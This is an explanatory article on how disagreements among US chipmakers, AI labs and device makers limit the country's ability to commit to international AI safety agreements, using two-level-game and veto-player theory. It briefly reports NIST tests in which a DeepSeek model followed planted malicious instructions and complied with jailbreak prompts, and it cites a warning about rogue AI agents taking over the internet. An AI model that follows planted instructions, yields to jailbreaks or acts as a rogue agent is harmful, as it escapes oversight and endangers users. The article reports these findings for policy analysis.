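# When a nation's AI firms disagree: who can commit it to safety agreements

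## How a country's promise abroad depends on agreement at home

An AI safety agreement is a promise between countries to limit, test, monitor or report on advanced AI, whether or not international law makes it binding. Governments negotiate and sign these agreements, but most of what they cover belongs to companies. In the United States, frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable models. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and device makers such as Apple and Dell sell the phones, computers and servers on which people can run models of their own. A president who promises another country that American AI will slow down depends on these companies to keep the promise, and they often want opposite things from it.

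How hard that is depends on what the agreement would require, and the requirements fall very unevenly.

### What an agreement would require of each kind of company

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most set a threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and regulate whatever exceeds it. They recommend a treaty that would add audits of the models and of the labs' security and management. An international network of government safety institutes could then pause development if the risks looked unacceptable.

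Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would go much further. Under the agreement they drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would stop labs from repeating training runs they had already completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

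Other plans aim to gain time instead of setting a ceiling. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises "Plan A", a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training continues only in audited clusters. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) makes a simpler proposal, to give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

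For chipmakers, the burden would fall on sales. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) catalogued checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They had in mind export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, but they add that the same checks could help monitor future agreements on AI. A chipmaker could keep records that let an auditor trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre. It could investigate who really owns a customer before it sells. Its chips could also reply to signals from trusted servers at known locations, and the delay in each reply would limit how far away the chip could be. Avellar and Grunewald rate the delay check as highly effective and the paper trail as weak, partly because people forge documents. They also note that the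 Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. They conclude that the most workable checks rely on private companies, which means that in practice the government would depend in good part on sellers to police their own sales.

Device makers are the difficult case. *Nexus* (2026), a proposal for choosing and testing models on personal devices, notes that phones, laptops and desktop computers can already run language models offline. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that once developers compress a capable model enough to run on consumer hardware, regulators can no longer use large cloud providers as a chokepoint.

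Whether a safety agreement has to cover small machines depends on whether labs have already built a dangerous model. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, while a few GPUs can run the finished model. An agreement that prevents the training of dangerous models can therefore leave most devices alone. If a dangerous model already exists, governments would have to watch small machines as well, especially if it is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Device makers might then face limits on which models their products run.

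The draft by Scher and colleagues already forbids anyone to gather computing power worth more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. That was about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, so the rule would touch server sales and leave phones alone. It may not stay that way. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a job that needs 10,000 GPUs today would fit on one in a little over eight years; at the high estimate, in a little over two. (That arithmetic ignores memory limits and assumes the trend holds.)

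### Two-level games

The standard account of bargaining in this position comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) pictures a national leader sitting at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the other. Putnam called this a two-level game. At Level I the negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and at Level II each side's constituents decide whether to accept it. In practice these stages overlap, because leaders sound out their constituents before negotiating, and the expectation of a refusal at home can end the talks.

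A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home if constituents could only accept or reject them as written. The choice is limited in this way because both countries must accept the identical text, so a legislature that amends it has in effect rejected it unless the other side consents to the change. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap.

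The size of a win-set depends largely on how badly people would fare without a deal. Constituents who lose little when talks fail will accept few agreements. Putnam adds that when an agreement's burdens or benefits are concentrated, the people most affected will have special influence on the decision. For example, a chipmaker whose orders would keep growing if AI talks collapsed has little reason to compromise, and because a limit on training would directly reduce its sales, it has a strong reason to take part in the domestic negotiations.

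A company can have a say in ratification as Putnam used the word, which covers any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs in order to take effect. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, a formal act such as the two-thirds vote by which the US Senate consents to a treaty. The process does not have to be democratic. In 1930 Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Nor does it have to involve a vote. If a debtor government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's labour unions withhold the cooperation it requires, then for Putnam ratification has failed. A chipmaker that declines to produce usable sales records would be in much the same position as the unions.

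When ratification can fail, a country can break its promise voluntarily or involuntarily. In voluntary defection, the government could keep the promise but decides it would gain more by breaking it. In involuntary defection, the government means to keep the promise but cannot get it approved or carried out at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change. The two kinds of defection can look alike from abroad, and a government that has chosen to cheat may well blame its legislature.

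Public argument about AI agreements has mostly been about cheating. On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Gan models the same worry. Two countries pause, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the level where the leader stopped. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed two years later. With Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation holds for 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains by cooperating.

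Each country in this model is a single player with a single payoff, which is a reasonable simplification for studying cheating. It also means that a government can keep any promise it wants to keep. Putnam argued that a government may be unable to keep a promise even when it wants to, and that fear of this can be just as fatal to a deal as fear of cheating.

The main case in Putnam's article is an economic summit held in Bonn in 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift government controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Congress had been obstructing decontrol since the Nixon years, so Carter's negotiators had to persuade the other governments both that he could not promise to act faster and that he could deliver this much. In April 1979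 Carter decided to lift the controls gradually by administrative action, and American prices rose to world levels by October 1981. Putnam argues that the bargain worked because each government contained a powerful minority that already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other countries were demanding. His argument also implies that foreign pressure alone would not have been enough, which is less encouraging for AI diplomacy.

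### Veto players

Under Putnam's broad definition of ratification, any refusal that wrecks a promise can count as failed ratification, so the theory can explain every failure after the event. To be more useful, it has to identify beforehand whose refusal would matter. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, provides a test by defining a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before policy can change. The US constitution makes the president, the House and the Senate veto players, and Tsebelis allows that powerful interest groups can be veto players too, at least in their own policy areas. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, concludes that large departures from existing policy become impossible when veto players are many, far apart in their views and internally united. A chipmaker that merely lobbies against an agreement is not a veto player by this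 test, but one that holds the only records by which anyone could check the agreement might be.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B are negotiating only over how many months A will delay its next large training runs. A is home to several frontier labs and one dominant chipmaker. The labs will accept any delay up to 9 months. They would rather slow down under a common rule than stop alone while their rivals carry on, a predicament that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes among real labs. The chipmaker will accept at most 2 months, because delayed training means delayed orders. B will sign only if the delay is at least 4 months.

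| Whose consent A needs | Delays A can approve | Delays B will sign | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs and chipmaker | up to 2 months | 4 months or more | none |
| Labs only | up to 9 months | 4 months or more | 4 to 9 months |
| Labs and chipmaker, after a side payment to the chipmaker | up to 5 months | 4 months or more | 4 to 5 months |

If both the labs and the chipmaker must consent, A's win-set ends at 2 months, the lower of the labs' limit of 9 and the chipmaker's limit of 2. B needs at least 4 months, so no deal is possible, even if the labs raise their limit to 20. If only the labs must consent, any deal from 4 to 9 months is possible. Nobody has changed their mind, and the chipmaker still objects to anything above 2 months, but it can no longer veto a deal.

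A side payment is a benefit offered in return for consent. Putnam gives the example of the Panama Canal Treaty, for which the Carter White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects. A side payment can come from the leader's own government or from the foreign one. It is useful to the extent that it makes ratification more likely, which may have little to do with its value to the country as a whole. In the invented case, a payment to the labs would be wasted, as would one that moves the chipmaker from 2 months to 3. Moving the chipmaker to 4 months makes exactly one deal possible, and moving it to 5 makes any deal from 4 to 5 months possible.

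The form of compensation also matters. A's government might promise to buy chips itself, or it might offer the chipmaker licences to sell more of them to B. The licences appear inexpensive and B would welcome them, but they could win the chipmaker's consent while making the agreement too fragile to keep, by giving B more computing power. In Gan's calibration, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

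The example also shows how involuntary defection comes about. Suppose A's government believes that only the labs count and signs for 6 months. The labs stop on schedule. The chipmaker, which never agreed, withholds the sales records that B needs to confirm that no hidden cluster is still training, and B concludes that A is cheating. Had B foreseen this, it would have asked for more at the outset or refused to sign, because a doubtful promise is worth less to the country that receives it. (A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who may point to opposition at home in order to win concessions abroad, a tactic known as tying hands.)

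Whether the United States can commit itself to a safety agreement therefore depends on whose consent it needs. One answer is that the president can commit the country alone, using powers the office already has. Another is that only an act of Congress can bind the firms, because without a law they remain free to refuse. The third is that the leading companies must commit themselves, because no government can keep its promise without the models, chips and records they hold.

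## Where American chipmakers, AI labs and device makers stand

American AI companies argued in public over three questions in 2025 and 2026: whether to sell advanced chips to China, whether to restrict open-weight models from Chinese developers, and whether the labs should slow down together. Each company's position mostly followed from what it sells, but the companies split differently on each question.

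Nvidia and AMD gain from every additional buyer of their processors, American or Chinese, and lose orders under any rule that shrinks the market or reduces the amount of AI training. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to closed models, whose parameters they don't release. For them, chips are an expense, and a Chinese lab that gives away a good model is a competitor. Apple's and Dell's machines are worth more to buyers when good models to run on them are cheap or free.

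Several of the largest companies belong to more than one of these groups. Google trains frontier models, designs AI chips and sells phones. Microsoft rents out computing power, trains its own models and is a major investor in OpenAI. Samsung makes chips and phones. These companies' positions are harder to predict because a rule that hurts one part of the business may help another.

### Chip sales to China

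The dispute over chips is the oldest of the three. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described it as a lobbying battle between chip suppliers and model developers. In the first week of December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, both went to Washington to make their case on chip exports.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argues that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. He says Chinese buyers will depend on American technology as long as American companies can sell there, and that if those companies leave, Huawei will have the market to itself. Members of the Trump administration share this view, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), although Secretary of State Marco Rubio has supported tighter controls. Nvidia also has a lot of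 money at stake; Huang put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025. AMD, which sells competing processors, has the same interest in Chinese customers, though Nvidia has led the public argument.

EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Anthropic gives up no revenue by taking this position. It buys computing power, so fewer exports could only help its supply, and the Chinese labs that would get fewer chips are its competitors.

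The main fight in 2025 was over the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting advanced processors to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia opposed it, while Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon backed it. Microsoft and Amazon buy many of Nvidia's chips for their data centres and would have had priority over buyers in those countries. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December.

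The same month, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful processor though not its most advanced, to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the government began to consider applications for H200 exports case by case. This followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could take a share of the proceeds through a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jones describes an earlier deal that let Nvidia resume selling the weaker H20 chip to China while giving the government 15% of the revenue.

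Sales started slowly, partly because China blocked imports. By July the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that shipments were still "trivial", in remarks quoted by ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. At that rate, sales would total $9.6 billion a year, about a fifth of the market Huang described, and a 25% tariff would bring the Treasury $2.4 billion a year.

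Those sales suggest that China's domestic substitutes had not caught up, since Chinese companies were still willing to spend billions on an American chip that was a generation old. Huang can take this as proof that China will stay dependent if the United States lets it buy, while Amodei can argue that it proves the controls deny Chinese labs something they badly want. The sales figures don't show which of them is right about the long run.

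On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before because of a scandal about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that investigators are examining over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. At Trump's urging, Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after announcing his resignation, and by December 1 he was again telling Congress that American companies should compete for Chinese customers. A foreign government trying to predict what Nvidia would accept might have had to change its prediction twice in a month.

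The Megaspeed affair matters for safety agreements because it tested whether anyone can tell where the chips are. McGuire (2026) gives the chronology in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. In late 2023 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later a newly formed Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and almost no money. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

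Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told Congress he believed Nvidia had complied with every export control and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Senators then pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found his answers evasive. McGuire thinks investigators will have to go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find the number. This is a difficulty for the checks that Avellar and Grunewald consider most workable, since those checks depend on such records.

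### The defence bill for 2027

Congress had begun to act before the scandal. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The act would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class processors, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The government already restricts these sales, but the act would prevent a president from lifting the restriction during that time. It would not restrict sales of the H200. A companion measure, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of certain lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

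Sponsors like the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But it can stall over issues unrelated to chips. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked it to protest the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Opponents of the chip measures asked Congress to leave them out. Tiahrt, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), called for a bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

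House and Senate leaders had agreed to include three chip bills, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last approval needed was that of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this the first time he had signalled support. Until then, Scott had been a veto player in Tsebelis's strict sense. No chipmaker had that power, so if Nvidia hoped to stop the bills, it needed someone like Scott to block them.

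That same morning Scott opened the Senate's hearing with Huang. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott and Warren agree on little else about AI. Warren wants to rein in its development generally, while Scott spoke of a race that the country must win. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of December 5, though McGuire expected it to pass the chip measures by the end of the year.

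The administration had already issued rules on November 16 that require a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that forbid Chinese companies to rent large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy. Nvidia thus lost ground with both the executive and Congress in a matter of weeks, less than a year after it won the H200 decision.

### Open-weight models

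By the summer of 2026, many American companies were using Chinese open-weight models because they were good and cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic had spent several weeks warning about them. One OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the Chinese models "excellent" and said American companies should not be afraid to use them. A group of start-ups urged the White House not to restrict the models, and one founder predicted that restrictions would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business.

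On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 companies in a letter asking policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). IBM, Dell and Palantir also signed. The signers argued that such models support research and competition and give companies more control over their own data.

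Their business interests point the same way. A company gains when products its customers need alongside its own become cheaper. Free models increase demand for Nvidia's processors, Dell's servers and the computing power that Microsoft rents out. They hurt companies that sell closed models, because customers who can download a free model that is nearly as good have less reason to pay for a closed one. Microsoft, which signed, has money on both sides because it has invested in OpenAI and also rents computing power to other companies.

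Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei said on July 27 that the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on what a model can do and how people might misuse it, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Lower-risk open models would stay available, and developers of models capable of serious harm would face stronger evaluations. Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls and action against what American labs describe as industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

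Some evidence supports the labs' worries about security. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American reference models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a separate test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic adds that these results apply to the DeepSeek versions NIST tested, not to every Chinese or open-weight model. The results fit Amodei's case for judging models individually better than they fit the case for a ban by country of origin.

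American officials were considering sanctions on Chinese developers accused of improper distillation. On July 27, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures, which could affect American companies that took no part in the dispute.

### The call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the lab formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had conspicuously stayed out of earlier industry appeals for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis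 of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though Hassabis added that the details needed work.

The AI labs had agreed on a direction but on little else. Amodei wanted governments to coordinate the labs and outside evaluators to work inside them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow such evaluators. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and Altman called for a compact between Washington and Beijing, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*. Nobody specified a number of months or a limit on computing power. Unlike the labs in the invented example of countries A and B, these labs have not said how long a delay they would accept, and they may not know.

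Amodei wrote that the democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. The labs would therefore agree to a longer slowdown only if China joined.

Huang rejected the idea. He said each company should pace itself until it was confident in its product, and that "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). He also suggested that the labs' alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks was also a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly said that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm.

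Nvidia's potential loss is less obvious here than in the dispute over China. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic would not reduce chip orders. A cap on training would, but labs would still need chips to run their existing models. Huang may be objecting to where the proposals could lead, or he may simply disagree with them. Meta's interest is easier to guess, since a shared limit on the pace of development would favor companies that are ahead over one trying to catch up.

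Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a position between the camps. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of evaluators inside the labs, but objected to leaving the effort to the frontier labs, saying that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and must include other countries, other companies and universities. This position suits Microsoft, which both depends on frontier labs and competes with them. It also means that the four labs could not count on Microsoft to support a slowdown they negotiated alone.

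### Device makers

Dell is the only large device maker that took a clear side in these disputes, when it signed the July letter. The executives whose September statements Huamani collected run AI labs, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, and none of them heads a company that mainly sells phones or computers. What Apple, Dell, Qualcomm and Samsung stand to lose has to be inferred from their businesses, and it differs by company.

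Dell has the most direct stake because it sells servers full of AI processors, so it shares Nvidia's interest in large training projects. It would also have to do some of the paperwork if a safety agreement required companies to track chips, because many processors reach their final owner inside a server. Megaspeed shows why an inspector would care about server makers. One of its main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker. Companies could sell chips to Aivres without a licence because export controls did not cover Chinese firms inside the United States.

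Apple sells phones and laptops, and Qualcomm sells processors to companies that make them. A cap on frontier training would not directly affect either business, but a limit on which models people may run at home would hurt both by removing one reason to buy a more powerful device. Apple is also exposed to trade retaliation because it assembles and sells many of its products in China.

Samsung, a South Korean company, makes phones and also manufactures chips that other companies design. The November export rules reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at Samsung and its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Samsung can therefore lose chip business because of these rules, and it answers to the South Korean government, which Washington would have to persuade separately.

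By Putnam's reasoning about concentrated costs, Apple and Qualcomm have little reason to fight a treaty that covers only large data centres, but strong reason to fight one that also covers phones and other personal devices. A negotiator who later needs to add those devices cannot assume that companies which ignored the first agreement will ignore the second.

### Suspicions about motive

Critics of the labs think the companies want rules that shut out rivals. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bending the rules, or the agency that enforces them, to its own advantage. After the September endorsements Sacks, who had left government by then, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they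 didn't, he would know the endorsements were another bid for capture.

Some of the proposals lend some support to his argument. Fixed costs such as hosting evaluators are a bigger burden for a small lab than for a large one. Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, which would give established labs a say over one another's products and perhaps over a newcomer's. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Restrictions on open-weight models would remove the cheapest alternative to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Berkowitz points to another motive, saying that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the pause Senator Bernie Sanders wants to impose.

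However, the labs have asked for several things that would cost them money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic opposed the blanket ban on Chinese open models, though a company trying to shut out rivals would have wanted one. The labs can also answer Sacks's dare by arguing that a lab that slows down alone may only hand its lead to a competitor that does not. It is impossible to tell from statements whether that is the real reason or a convenient one. It would be easier to tell if the government offered the labs a binding rule that they had to accept or refuse.

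Chipmakers are suspected of presenting the protection of their sales as a national interest. The link between money and argument is more direct in their case. Nvidia would gain billions of dollars a quarter if Huang's case for exports prevailed, and he pressed that case with the president in person. McGuire thinks the hearings revealed, at a minimum, a massive compliance failure inside the company. Huang's argument about Huawei could still be right. A ban could strengthen Chinese chipmakers whatever his motives, and people with no stake in the outcome make the same argument. But a government should not rely on Nvidia's own estimate of how much a safety agreement would harm the country.

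Lobbying reports give some indication of companies' effort, though not of their sincerity. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives these figures for federal lobbying.

| Company | Spending, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Oracle | $2 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic had more than doubled its lobbying spending in a year, and OpenAI had nearly doubled its own. Together they spent two and a half times as much as Nvidia, but barely half as much as Meta. These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. The two labs listed cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so the table doesn't show how much any company spent lobbying on chips or a slowdown. The totals also don't measure access, such as Huang's meeting with Trump about exports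 in December 2025.

### How the coalitions shift

Nvidia opposed new restrictions every time, but Microsoft changed sides. It sided with Anthropic against Nvidia on the GAIN AI Act, when it stood to receive more chips, and with Nvidia in July 2026, when free models would bring it more cloud customers. In September it shared the labs' goal but agreed with their critics about who should be in charge. Meta and Microsoft signed the same letter in July but disagreed about pacing less than two months later.

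A president who wants support at home for an agreement with China can therefore gain or lose allies by changing its other terms. If the agreement combined slower training with more licences to sell chips to Chinese buyers, Nvidia might drop its objections and Beijing might like the terms. Anthropic would have reason to object, because by Amodei's reasoning every chip that narrows the American lead also shortens the time the United States can slow down without losing it. Tighter chip controls would keep Anthropic's support but make the agreement much harder for Beijing to sign. A promise to leave open-weight models alone would please Microsoft, Meta and Dell without any concession on chips, but it would last only until someone released an open model dangerous enough to need controlling.

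## The view that the president can commit the country alone

On the first of the three views, the president can commit the country without the consent of Nvidia, Microsoft or the labs. A president who had to win over each of them first might never sign anything. On this view, the president negotiates with foreign leaders, concludes an agreement in the country's name, and already has enough legal power over companies to make them carry it out.

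Much of this argument dates back to 1788, when John Jay wrote in *The Federalist* that treaty negotiations sometimes need "perfect secrecy and immediate despatch". AI gives both points some force. Amodei's warning about rogue agents gave a timeline as short as six months, while the Senate took more than eight months to approve New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Secrecy matters because a government may refuse to admit that one of its labs has lost control of a model unless the admission stays private. John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by privately promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, a promise he was unwilling to make in public.

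A president can also speak for the country while its companies argue. On November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the relationship between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping now defines relations between the United States and China (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Foreign governments may not distinguish carefully between a country and its companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, cites evidence that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing will hold the president responsible for what American labs do, the president is the natural person to make promises about their conduct.

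These arguments explain why a president should negotiate. Whether the president can also commit the country depends on power over firms that refuse. The Supreme Court's most quoted praise of presidential power abroad came in a case against such a firm, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). The Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations and allowed the prosecution of the company, which was accused of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia in defiance of an embargo. But Franklin Roosevelt had imposed that embargo under a resolution of Congress.

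### Agreements without a treaty vote

A president can conclude an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require, and has two main ways to do so without going back to Congress.

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces and recognising foreign governments. These agreements can bind private companies. In January 1981 Jimmy Carter secured the release of American hostages in Iran, partly by agreeing to end companies' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that had sued Iran for unpaid work, challenged the arrangement and lost in the Supreme Court. This is probably the best precedent for the presidential view, because a president took something valuable from an unwilling company to keep a promise abroad. However,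 the court ruled this way partly because Congress had long accepted presidents settling such claims, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow. Congress has no similar history of letting presidents decide how much computing power a company may use.

The president can also rely on a statute that Congress passed earlier, sometimes decades earlier. For example, the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let presidents cut tariffs by up to half in return for similar cuts abroad, without another vote in Congress. Similarly, the president can join an agreement that existing law allows the government to carry out, as the Obama administration did in 2013 with the Minamata Convention, which limits mercury pollution. The president could join a safety agreement on chip exports in the same way, since Congress has already given the executive branch the power to control those exports.

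A third instrument, the political commitment, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, has no force in international law. A president can make one about almost anything, because it imposes no legal duty on anyone, including the companies that would have to act on it.

Treaties approved by the Senate are now a small minority of American international agreements. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the United States concluded 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first 50 years under the Constitution. Between 1939 and 1989 it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties made up less than 6%. Oona Hathaway's *Treaties' End* (2008) counted 375 treaties between 1980 and 2000 and 2,744 agreements that rested on legislation, or about seven for every treaty. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), by Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Hathaway,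 found that nonbinding political commitments increasingly overshadow both kinds of binding agreement and include many of the most consequential American agreements of recent years.

These counts give a routine arrangement on scientific exchanges the same weight as an arms control treaty. They show that other countries are used to dealing with presidents who skip the Senate, but they are weaker evidence on whether a president could use this route to restrain some of the country's largest companies.

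### Powers over companies

In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that Truman needed authority from Congress, even in wartime. A president who wants to control an AI company therefore needs a statute that allows it.

The strongest statute for this purpose is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department decides who may sell advanced chips abroad. Commerce can change its rules without the public comment period that most regulations require, and the act leaves companies little room to challenge them in court. Chipmakers can't export these chips without permission, so it hardly matters whether they agree. A president can offer another country more chips or threaten it with fewer, as Trump did when he allowed sales of the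 H200 but not of Nvidia's better processors. The chip measures in the defence bill would remove part of that choice.

Export controls apply when something crosses a border or a foreigner gets access to it. The Biden administration extended them in January 2025 to cover the parameters of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration dropped that rule in May. Even under that rule, export controls would not have stopped an American lab from training a model in Texas for American customers.

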